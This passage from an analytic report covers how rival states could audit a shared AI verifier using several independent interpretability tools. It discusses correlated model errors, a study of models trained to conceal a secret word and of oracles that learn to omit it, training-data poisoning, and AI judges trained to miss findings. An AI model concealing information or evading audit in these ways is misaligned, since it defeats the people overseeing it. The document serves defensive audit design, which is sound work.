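Random numbers thus produce almost the same figure as the three models, but the models' errors may still be related. Their forecasts were much better than random, which reduces the part of the correlation that comes from the outcome, but Spiro did not separate that part from the rest. He could do so by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, since the outcome is constant within each group. Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need human errors calculated in the same way on the same questions.

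All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Their errors also followed a similar pattern across subjects to those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87), as one would expect if the models had learned the pattern from human writing. But that correlation is based on only five subject categories and could easily be chance. The three models are also several generations old.

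The same problem arises when explainers state the probability that the verifier is biased and testers subtract the true answer. The explainers' errors will then appear related even when they are not.

### Where shared errors come from

The reason three explainers all miss a fault doesn't affect the audit's result, but it does affect the remedy. The most obvious cause is that developers collect much of the same public text. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. If each model had been wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, all four would have been wrong on only about 24 questions.

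Fukui attributes the shared errors to the texts all the models learn from. That is plausible for little-known scripts, where the models would all have learned from the same few pages, but he did not test it by varying the training text. Some of the errors may also be disagreements about definitions. About 75 concern whether a script had a religious use, which a reasonable person could answer either way for many scripts. The other 97 are harder to explain this way.

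Shared text also creates an opportunity for sabotage. Someone who filled public websites with text that falsely describes one state's influence campaigns as ordinary advertising might affect models in all three states at once. The size of this risk is unknown, but the parties could reduce it by including some training text that only one of them holds.

Models can also inherit errors from one another through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* that September that they had not intentionally included such outputs in their base model's training data, although some of the web pages they used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because neither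 company publishes its training data. But even on DeepSeek's account, one developer's errors can reach another's model through the web without anyone intending it.

Many developers start from the same openly available model, and the connection may not be public. When two related Llama models on the Helm leaderboard both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A model from Google and another from the company Writer both erred on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If B declared that its explainer was independent of A's, the other parties could use the same comparison to look for a hidden common origin. A low rate of matching errors would not prove independence, because further training can change a model's answers without removing everything it inherited.

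Explainers can also pick up the same errors in the final stage of training. If A, B and C all started their autoencoders on the summaries that Claude wrote for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, they would share Claude's biases even if their underlying models were otherwise unrelated. Shared feature labels or a shared adapter can have the same effect. These shared components are the easiest to replace, since each party can write its own summaries and labels without training a new language model.

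How a model learns from feedback seems to matter less, at least in one test. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with a common method that rewards preferred answers, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Because the experiment used small models and limited training, it does not rule out that the much longer training of leading models makes them more alike. Goel and colleagues' results for models with an alternative to the usual architecture suggest that changing the architecture may not help much either. Explainers could in principle also coordinate deliberately, but they can share errors without coordinating.

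### Another developer or another country

It is not clear how much a change of developer makes an explainer more independent of A's, let alone a change of country. B's officials might still assume that an explainer from their own country is more independent than one from a second developer in A. Three studies of models acting as judges compared error correlations within a family of models, usually from one developer, with correlations between families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product data for online shops. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Hossain and colleagues compared the leading models in their study.

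| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Some of the judges in *SynthAVE* seem to be the same model with different prompts, which may explain why switching to a different model family helped most there. The task also matters. Hossain and colleagues found that a small model run with two different prompts shared more errors between its own two runs than with other models on one set of questions, but fewer on another.

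Kohli's panel gives the best available hint about national differences, because it contained six American models, two Chinese ones and one French one. The French Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 had the third most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.56. The two pairs with higher correlations each combined models from two American companies. DeepSeek's errors were among the most correlated with those of the rest of the panel, so removing it made the remaining judges slightly more independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

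These results give B little reason to expect that the errors of a model from another country will be much more independent. However, Kohli did not aim to compare countries, and two Chinese models are too few to represent a national industry. When people disagree about a sentence, the models may also share a defensible reading that the majority rejected. Every pair of models in Fukui's study also had similar patterns of error, including the pairs with DeepSeek, but that comparison used only ten kinds of question.

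Other research compares wording instead of errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often write similar responses to open-ended requests, and that DeepSeek-V3's responses were about as similar to other models' responses as GPT-4o's were. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Of the response pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the original paper's threshold for near-identical answers. The reply leaves open whether models are converging. Either way, two explainers could make different mistakes while describing an activation in similar words, or share a mistake and word it differently.

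*CIBuzzBench* (2026) found a difference in technical errors that partly follows national lines. Models had to choose the English expression closest to a piece of Chinese internet slang. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro erred, they most often chose an expression with a similar use but a different meaning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max more often chose a literal translation. Giving the instructions in Chinese instead of English reduced the share of literal errors for all six models tested, so some of the difference depends on the language of the prompt. The comparison covers only the kinds of mistakes each model made, so the models may still have erred on the same questions.

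Political differences are easier to see. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) examined what models say about peoples who live on both sides of a border, such as the Lahu and the Kachin. It found a pattern in DeepSeek-V3.2 that it calls political substitution. In a second group of models, the pattern appeared nine times in answers from the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Max and never in answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. But every model failed one question about the Lahu in every language tested. The paper describes that question as its only candidate for a gap common to the training data of language models in general.

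An audit could easily confuse these two kinds of difference. If a record mentions a disputed territory, A's and B's explainers may describe it differently because their developers trained them to follow different political lines. The reports would then look independent even if both explainers missed that the verifier treats records from A more leniently. Testers should therefore score politically neutral cases separately. To find out whether a second country adds anything beyond a second developer, they would need to compare pairs of equally accurate models, some from two developers in one country and some from developers in different countries. No study described here made that comparison.

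### A blind spot that comes from training

The closest evidence about explainers themselves comes from an experiment in which activation oracles lost the ability to report particular words. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Some copies would give clues without saying the word, while others refused to help. The researchers then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, and a base oracle on the original model's activations. All the oracles learned from the same questions and answers.

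Oracles were worse at reading the model whose activations they learned from, contrary to what one might expect. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the secret word from the clue-giving copies trained only on the word game.

| What the oracle learned from | Exact word | Exact word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
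| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The base oracle's 94% is much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported on their own secret-word test, but the two tests used different models and prompts, so only the differences within the table matter here. All the oracles did worse on copies that refused to help, and the gaps between them were smaller. Even on those copies, learning from a model with the same word gave no reliable advantage.

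The information was still present in the oracle's own activations, where a simple classifier could identify the secret word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the problem to the later steps, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from a band of middle layers made the correct word much more likely again, but removing them from the early layers did not help.

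A further test showed that the blind spot comes from the oracle, not the model under examination. The researchers trained a model to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret. Oracles that had learned from a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracles did the reverse. An auditor with only one of these oracles would probably have missed one of the words, but could have found both with one oracle of each kind.

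A likely explanation is that the secret word was present throughout an oracle's training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to leave it out. The same could happen with the verifier. If a bias towards A affects the verifier's activations whenever it reads a record, an oracle trained on those activations will be constantly exposed to the bias without ever having to mention it. If A, B and C all trained their oracles on the verifier in the same way, all three oracles might learn to omit the bias that the parties were looking for.

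This is a good reason for the parties to vary what their explainers learn from. One party could train an oracle on the verifier, and another could train one on the general model the supplier made it from, if the supplier agreed to release that model. The second oracle would resemble the base oracle, which did best in the experiment. It would help only with faults that entered during the verifier's own training, because a fault in the general model would be present in both. A third oracle could learn from several unrelated models, though it would be somewhat less accurate on the verifier.

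The experiment does not show whether explainers built from different language models would also have different blind spots. The researchers varied the secret word, but every model and oracle began as Qwen3-8B. An oracle built from B's own model might avoid the blind spot, or it might learn the same omission from the same activations. The experiment also used only five words, each a deliberate secret in a guessing game, and a real bias would be less clear-cut. The parties could repeat the experiment with an explainer built from each state's model and record which cases each explainer misses.

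## Calculating what agreement between explainers is worth

If all three explainers report that the verifier is sound, B's officials have to decide how much that should lower their estimate of the chance of a fault. The reduction depends partly on how often each explainer misses a fault, but much more on how often all three miss the same one.

### One clean report and three

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an explainer of an AI verifier. Before the audit, the verifier has a 10% chance of having a fault. Each explainer misses 20% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound verifiers, and the explainers' false alarms are independent. A report is clean if it finds no fault.

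Imagine 1,000 such verifiers, 100 with a fault and 900 without. A single explainer would give a clean report to 20 of the faulty ones (20% of 100) and 855 of the sound ones (95% of 900). The chance of a fault after one clean report is therefore

20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

If the explainers miss faults independently, all three miss the same fault with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so 0.8 of the 100 faulty verifiers would get three clean reports. All three clear a sound verifier with a probability of 0.95³ = 0.857, which makes 771.6 of the 900. After three clean reports, the chance of a fault is

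0.8 / (0.8 + 771.6) ≈ 0.10%

Now suppose that a shared blind spot accounts for half of each explainer's misses. All three explainers then miss the same 10% of faults. Each still misses 20% overall, so it must miss another 10% of all faults from among the remaining 90%, a rate of 0.10 / 0.90 = 11.1%. If these separate misses are independent,

all three miss = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.10 + 0.001 = 0.101

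About 10.1 of the 100 faulty verifiers would get three clean reports, and the chance of a fault is

10.1 / (10.1 + 771.6) ≈ 1.3%

The second and third reports lower the chance from 2.3% to 1.3%. An official who wrongly assumed independence would put it at 0.10%, about twelve times too low.

The three states may also draw different conclusions from the same reports, even if each reasons correctly, because they began with different levels of suspicion. If B's officials had first put the chance of a fault at 50% and A's at 1%, three clean reports with this blind spot would lower B's estimate to 10.6% and A's to about 0.1%.

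### The floor that more explainers cannot lower

Let *m* be each explainer's miss rate and *s* the share of faults in the blind spot. For *n* explainers,

all *n* miss = *s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but *s* stays the same. In the example, adding more such explainers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 10%. Even if they never raised a false alarm, a hundred clean reports would still leave a chance of 10 / (10 + 900), or 1.1%, that the verifier had a fault.

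The table shows how the result for three explainers changes with the shared fraction, which is the proportion of each explainer's misses that comes from the blind spot. The other inputs stay the same.

| Shared fraction of misses | Faults that all three miss | Chance of a fault after three clean reports | Correlation between two explainers' misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.10% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.34% | 0.08 |
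| 0.5 | 10.1% | 1.3% | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 18.0% | 2.3% | 0.88 |

The remaining risk more than triples when the shared fraction is only 0.1. At 0.9, three explainers provide no more assurance than one. Language model judges from different families have error correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. If explainers' misses follow the same pattern as judges' errors, the shared fraction would be about 0.4 to 0.5.

Engineers use a similar quantity, the β-factor, for equipment with duplicate parts. It is the probability that, when one part fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a British report that claimed to have data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. The report's example is a system that works if two of its three components work, and must fail less than 0.1% of the time. Components that failed 1.8% of the time would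 be good enough if failures were independent, but with realistic common causes they would have to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

Littlewood also doubts that the β-factor stays constant as components improve, because improvements may remove separate failures and leave the common ones. The same could happen to explainers. If better training cut each explainer's miss rate from 20% to 12% without shrinking their shared blind spot, the shared fraction of misses would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. The chance of a fault after three clean reports would still be about 1.3%, although each explainer would look much better on its own.

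### An experiment with 27 versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the majority of the outputs decide. This method, N-version programming, depends on the teams rarely making the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with one another. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

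Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The researchers' early analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so including students from a second university had not prevented common mistakes.

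One of these faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Two explainers could similarly share a blind spot but have different miss rates, so different miss rates are not evidence of different blind spots.

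Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accuse these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

Extra versions were still useful despite this result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when three versions voted, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single version. However, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A, B and C will have only one trio of explainers, so a good average over all possible trios does not guarantee that theirs is reliable.

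*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and the coding company Cursor produced 48 versions that passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Taking a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have had less than one failure.

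The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The parties could also cause joint failures by giving every explainer the same badly worded question. For example, "origin" in "Did the record's origin matter?" could mean the country or the particular data centre. Three explainers might all answer about the data centre and miss a bias towards the country.

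In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. This suggests that B would gain more from an explainer built on a different model than from new prompts for A's explainer.

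As in these experiments, explainers developed separately can still make the same mistakes, even if the groups developing them never communicate. The numbers from the experiments do not carry over to explainers, because a program's output either matches the reference or does not, whereas an explainer's prose may be partly right.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect joint failures. They define θ(*x*) as the proportion of all programs teams might write that would fail on input *x*. For an audit, *x* can stand for a fault in the verifier and θ(*x*) for the chance that a newly built explainer misses it. θ would be low for a fault that affects every verdict and high for one that appears only with an unusual combination of format and subject.

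Suppose two teams build their explainers with no contact at all. For any particular fault, their misses are then independent, and both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all faults gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E denotes the average and Var the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one fault to another. (E[θ])² would be the result under independence. A variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least this high, and it equals (E[θ])² only if every fault is equally hard to find.

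Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26

This is slightly more than the 0.25 expected from independent coins. Seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the second condition applies, and so more likely that the other coin will land tails too, even though neither coin influences the other. Similarly, learning that A's explainer missed a fault suggests that the fault is hard, so B's explainer has probably missed it too.

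The blind spot in the earlier example is an extreme case of this variation. There, θ is 1 for a tenth of faults and 0.111 for the rest. The average is 0.2 and the variance is about 0.071, so two explainers both miss 0.04 + 0.071 = 11.1% of faults. For *n* explainers, the joint miss rate is E[θⁿ]. As *n* grows, this falls towards the share of faults that no explainer of this kind could find.

Even a partial blind spot can cause trouble. If each explainer had a 10% chance of finding any given fault among the hardest tenth, enough explainers would find nearly all of those faults, but it would take 22 to bring the joint miss rate below 1%. Three fully independent explainers would reach 0.8%.

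Those figures assume that one alarm is enough to start an investigation. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting, under which adding versions can raise the failure rate. If 60% of versions fail on some input, a larger group is more likely to have a failing majority. In one of their hypothetical cases, seven versions gave the lowest failure rate, and adding more raised it again.

### Using deliberately different methods

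Eckhardt and Lee treat every team as drawing on the same range of methods, with differences arising by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for methods A and B

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, Cov is negative and the pair does better than two independent explainers would.

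As an invented example, suppose half of all faults concern a record's origin and half concern its format. Suppose also that activation oracles miss 30% of the origin faults and 10% of the format faults, while natural language autoencoders miss 10% of the origin faults and 30% of the format faults. Each kind of explainer then misses 20% of all faults.

| Pair of explainers | Calculation | Both miss |
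|---|---|---|
| Two oracles | 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.1² | 5% |
| If misses were independent | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
| One oracle and one autoencoder | 0.3 × 0.1 | 3% |

Nobody has shown that the two kinds of explainer complement each other like this. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. An example with made-up data in Littlewood's 1996 paper may be more typical. A pair made of two different types of component fails 6.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% and 7.6% for pairs of a single type. If the components failed independently, the mixed pair would fail 2.9% of the time, so mixing the types helps but does not remove the common failures.

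The theory gives the parties a rule for choosing methods when they know little about them. If two methods are equally good on average, and a pair of explainers from one method would be as reliable as a pair from the other, a pair with one explainer from each should do better. With five explainers and three methods, a split of two, two and one would be better than three, one and one. This rule applies where one alarm is enough. Littlewood and Miller found no similarly simple rule for systems that need two out of three to agree.

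Methods are seldom equally good, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method can be so much worse than the usual one that the pair misses more faults. Suppose A's and B's explainers each miss 20% of faults and share half of those misses, so that together they miss 11.1%. A third explainer with the same miss rate and the same shared misses would lower this only to 10.1%. If C's explainer instead missed 40% of faults, but independently of the others, all three would miss 11.1% × 0.4 = 4.4%. The chance of a fault after three clean reports would then be about 0.6%, even if C's explainer had a false-alarm rate of 15%. C could therefore add more with a mediocre explainer than with a copy of the best one, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to the others'.

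### Why the shared part is hard to estimate

All these calculations require a value for the shared blind spot. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate θ(*x*) in practice, because this would take many separately developed versions and most projects have only two or three. The parties could instead count how many known faults all three of their explainers miss.

Suppose the parties test 50 known faults and all three explainers miss the same five. The estimated joint miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of a fault after three clean reports could be from 0.4% to 2.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate was below the 0.8% expected from independent explainers, the parties would need to test about 370 known faults and find that at least one explainer caught each of them.

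Safety engineers face the same difficulty with much rarer failures. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers must see about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a thousand uses. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. A higher failure rate could be acceptable in an audit than in an aircraft, but there is no collection of several hundred serious faults from real AI verifiers to test on.

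The parties would therefore have to make their own faults, which may not resemble real ones, and this could change the result. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between two methods' difficulty functions from two sets of data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs, whose faults were the students' own mistakes, and negative for an experiment in which researchers had inserted errors deliberately. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, which describes this comparison, calls the second case rather contrived, so it is weak evidence about inserted faults in general. But if the parties relied on a similar test, they might conclude that their explainers complemented one another when they shared a blind spot.

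Using tests to improve the explainers can also make their remaining errors more alike. About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs occurred in two or more versions. One explanation they offer is that ordinary debugging catches unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. If A, B and C all improved their explainers on the same set of made-up faults, the explainers could do very well on that set and still miss the same real faults.

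Since a measured shared fraction could easily be too low, the parties should state their conclusion for several values of the fraction. A government that would accept a 2.3% chance of a fault does not need to know whether the fraction is 0.1 or 0.9, but one that insists on less than 0.5% does. It probably could not learn this from a test with 50 faults.

### Agreement on a specific fault

If half of the misses are shared, three clean reports are about 8.5 times as likely from a sound verifier as from a faulty one (0.857 / 0.101). Because the explainers always miss at least 10% of faults together, clean reports can never raise the odds that the verifier is sound more than tenfold, while agreement on a specific fault can change the odds without such a limit.

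Suppose each record has twenty fields, and A's and B's explainers both report that one particular field, a code for the data centre's scheduling software, made the verifier more lenient. Assume that an explainer raising a false alarm picks a field at random, and that one detecting a real fault names the right field half the time. If the verifier is sound, the chance that both explainers raise a false alarm and name the same field is

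0.05 × 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.000125

If there is a fault, both explainers detect it with probability 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.111 = 0.711, and both name the right field with probability 0.711 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.178. This is about 1,400 times as high. Starting from a 10% chance, the chance of a fault becomes

(0.1 × 0.178) / (0.1 × 0.178 + 0.9 × 0.000125) ≈ 99.4%

The agreement is much weaker evidence if the explainers could have guessed the field. For example, the field might contain the name of a ministry in A, and the auditors might have asked whether the record's origin mattered. If every mistaken explainer picked that field, the chance of a fault would be 89%. If half of each explainer's false alarms also had a common cause, such as suspicious wording in the record, the chance of a fault would fall to 44%.

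The parties can estimate how easy a detail is to guess by giving the record and the question, without any activations, to several ordinary language models. If most of them name the same field as the explainers, the match is weak evidence about the verifier. The explainers may also have gotten the detail from a common source, such as the same faulty feature label or a shared adapter. This test would not detect that, so the parties would also have to check how they built the explainers.

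## Running a blind comparison with planted faults

To use these calculations, the parties need measured miss rates and reports that each team wrote independently. They could get both from a blind comparison. In it, no team sees another's report before finishing its own, and no team knows which of the verifiers it examines contain a planted fault, a known defect added to a test copy. To run such a comparison, the parties would have to borrow methods from cryptography, chemical weapons inspection and research on auditing language models.

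### Agreeing the questions and fixing the verifier

The parties first agree on the questions. Otherwise each could wait for the results and then choose the question that suits it. For example, if B's explainer mentioned formatting once in forty pages, B's officials could claim afterwards that formatting was the issue. One agreed question might be whether the verifier gives a milder verdict to the same conduct when the record comes from A. The possible answers could be "yes", "no", "only under a further condition" and "cannot tell". The last option means that a team whose explainer produced nothing usable doesn't have to report that it found no fault. The questions also need to include an open one about any other influence on the verdict, because the fault may be one that nobody thought to ask about.

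Next the parties freeze the version of the verifier, so that the model they audit is the one that judges the real records. They should hash the model file together with the instructions that accompany each record and the software settings, because a verdict depends on all three. Inspectors can then pick some past records at random and run them through the audited copy. If the settings make the verifier's output deterministic, the copy should return the same verdicts that the working verifier gave.

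In its first joint testing exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that small differences in method can have a large effect on results. The network, since renamed, has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Its members discovered the effect while debugging code and analysing results together, which rivals in a blind comparison could not do. The three states should therefore rehearse on public text first. Each would run the verifier on its own equipment, and together they would trace any difference in the verdicts or activations to its cause. They should standardise everything that reaches the explainers but not the explainers' own methods, since the reason for having three explainers is to have a variety of methods.

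The network's later exercises concerned language. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. UK AISI reports that the agents passed about 40% of the safety tests in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The comparable figure was about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. The institutes warn that the datasets were small and that the two exercises differed in other ways. Still, the parties should not assume that an explainer tested on short English texts will do as well on long records in the languages of A and B.

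### Drawing the records and sealing the reports

The parties then choose the records at random, because a state that could choose them itself would avoid the awkward ones. Rivals can make a random draw without trusting one another. Suppose there are *N* = 1,000,000 records, numbered from 0. Each state secretly picks a number and publishes a hash of it, and once all three hashes are public, the states reveal the numbers. The draw is

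r = (a + b + c) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. If the numbers are 412,508, 903,117 and 250,006, they add up to 1,565,631, and the draw is record 565,631. As long as one state picked its number at random and kept it secret, every record is equally likely. Without the hashes, the last state to speak could steer the draw to any record it liked. A state that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should treat a refusal as withdrawal from the audit.

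A random sample of all the records would contain few useful ones. If one record in a thousand resembles an influence campaign, a sample of 500 will probably include one or none. The parties should therefore sort the records by subject and country and sample each group separately. They can add the record that B complained about as a separate case.

Each team then examines the verifier, writes its report and commits to it by publishing

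commitment = hash(report, long random number)

This stops a nervous team from C from repeating B's answers, which would look like independent agreement, and stops A's team from waiting to see what it has to deny. The random number is needed because twenty questions with four options each allow only about 1.1 trillion different answer sheets. Without it, a rival with fast computers could hash every possible sheet and see which one matched.

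Even with commitments, officials from A and C could agree on their answers a week earlier. The teams should therefore learn which records they will examine only when the work begins, and have no outside contact until all three commitments are public. They then reveal their reports and random numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that no team has revised its findings. Last, the parties compare the reports using scoring rules they fixed along with the questions, so nobody can decide afterwards how close two answers must be to count as a match.

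### Comparing reports written in prose

One explainer might describe a passage as "promotional copy from satisfied customers" and another as "testimonials written in character". These descriptions could mean the same thing, or the second could hint that the customers do not exist. Fixed questions avoid this problem, but each team still has to match its explainer's prose to one of the options, and a team that suspects a bias may choose the option that fits its suspicion.

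Predictions leave less room for this. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues turned explanations into claims that a particular prompt edit would shift the rate of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They ran the edits and counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. The parties could write similar claims about the verifier, for example that replacing a ministry in A with one in B would sharply increase the share of "violation" verdicts. They would have to seal their predictions before anyone ran the edit, since a party that could see the result would not need to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues barred their predictors from making edits for the same reason.

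A team could also predict well by guessing. The parties should therefore give the same claims to an ordinary language model that has the records but not the activations, and credit an explainer only for what it adds. None of the explainers that Karvonen and colleagues tested improved on this baseline, and the result held when models from three different developers made the predictions. They also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

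People can judge the open answers. The panel should include judges from all three states, and someone should first remove the names and reword the texts, since a judge might recognise an explainer by its style. This is slow, so the parties will be tempted to use a single AI judge, as researchers often do. A good reason to use one is to keep the judging procedure the same for every tool. The tests in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) did this as far as possible, so that only the information from the tools differed.

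Between rivals, however, a single AI judge would bring back the common point of failure that separate explainers were meant to remove. If the judge did not recognise "the customer is a public body" as a remark about origin, it would miss that finding in all three reports. Its developer could also have trained it to miss such findings. Instead, each state's judge could score all three reports, and the parties could send any report with differing scores to the human panel. AI judges share errors too, so the panel should also check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

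### Who makes the faults and who grades the answers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has long tested the laboratories that analyse samples. In its regular proficiency tests, laboratories have to identify chemicals in prepared samples. OPCW inspectors can send parts of one sample to separate national laboratories designated for this work, and OPCW (2024) counted thirty such laboratories in 25 states after the 55th proficiency test. Politics also limits this system, since the US Senate approved the treaty on the condition that no sample taken on American soil leave the country for analysis.

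A designated laboratory must have outside accreditation and have succeeded in its last three proficiency tests, according to OPCW (2023). It must prove its competence again every year. If it fails, it may lose its status and can no longer receive authentic samples, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The organisation thus assumes that laboratories differ in skill and that a good one can get worse. States in an AI audit could not copy the penalty as easily, because excluding B's explainer would remove B's reason for accepting the result. They could instead publish each explainer's test scores next to its report.

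The OPCW also assigns sample preparation and evaluation to different laboratories. An Australian laboratory prepared the samples for the 51st test and a Spanish one evaluated the results (OPCW, 2022). For the next test, the organisation's own laboratory prepared the samples and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States evaluated the results (OPCW, 2023). The 26 laboratories nominated for that test came from 21 states, and the participants had two weeks to comment on their results or accept them.

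The parties could divide the work on planted faults in a similar way. One group would alter copies of the verifier inside the sealed facility, another would grade the answers, and neither would take part in the audit. Before the audit, the first group would publish a hash of each fault's description so that it could not later redefine a fault to match what a favoured team had found.

Each state will want to contribute faults that worry it, but its explainer cannot be graded on them. Suppose states A, B and C make 20 faults each and a neutral team makes 40. Each explainer's miss rate is then based on 80 faults, and each pair of explainers can be compared on the 60 that neither of their states made. Only the neutral team's 40 can show how often all three explainers miss the same fault, so that team's work matters most.

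The test also needs copies without a fault, or a team could get a perfect score by raising an alarm every time. LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* points out that in chemical tests of the time, the Livermore laboratory received two containers, one labelled as the sample and the other as a blank, whereas in a real case it would receive three unlabelled containers holding the authentic sample, a control and a blank. The laboratory therefore practised writing a report under the more realistic conditions.

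For the verifier, the blank would be an untouched copy, and the control would be a copy given as much extra training as the faulty ones, but on harmless material. Without controls, an explainer that picked out the faulty copies might only be detecting that they had been retrained, which would not help it find a fault present in the verifier from the start.

### What auditing games have found

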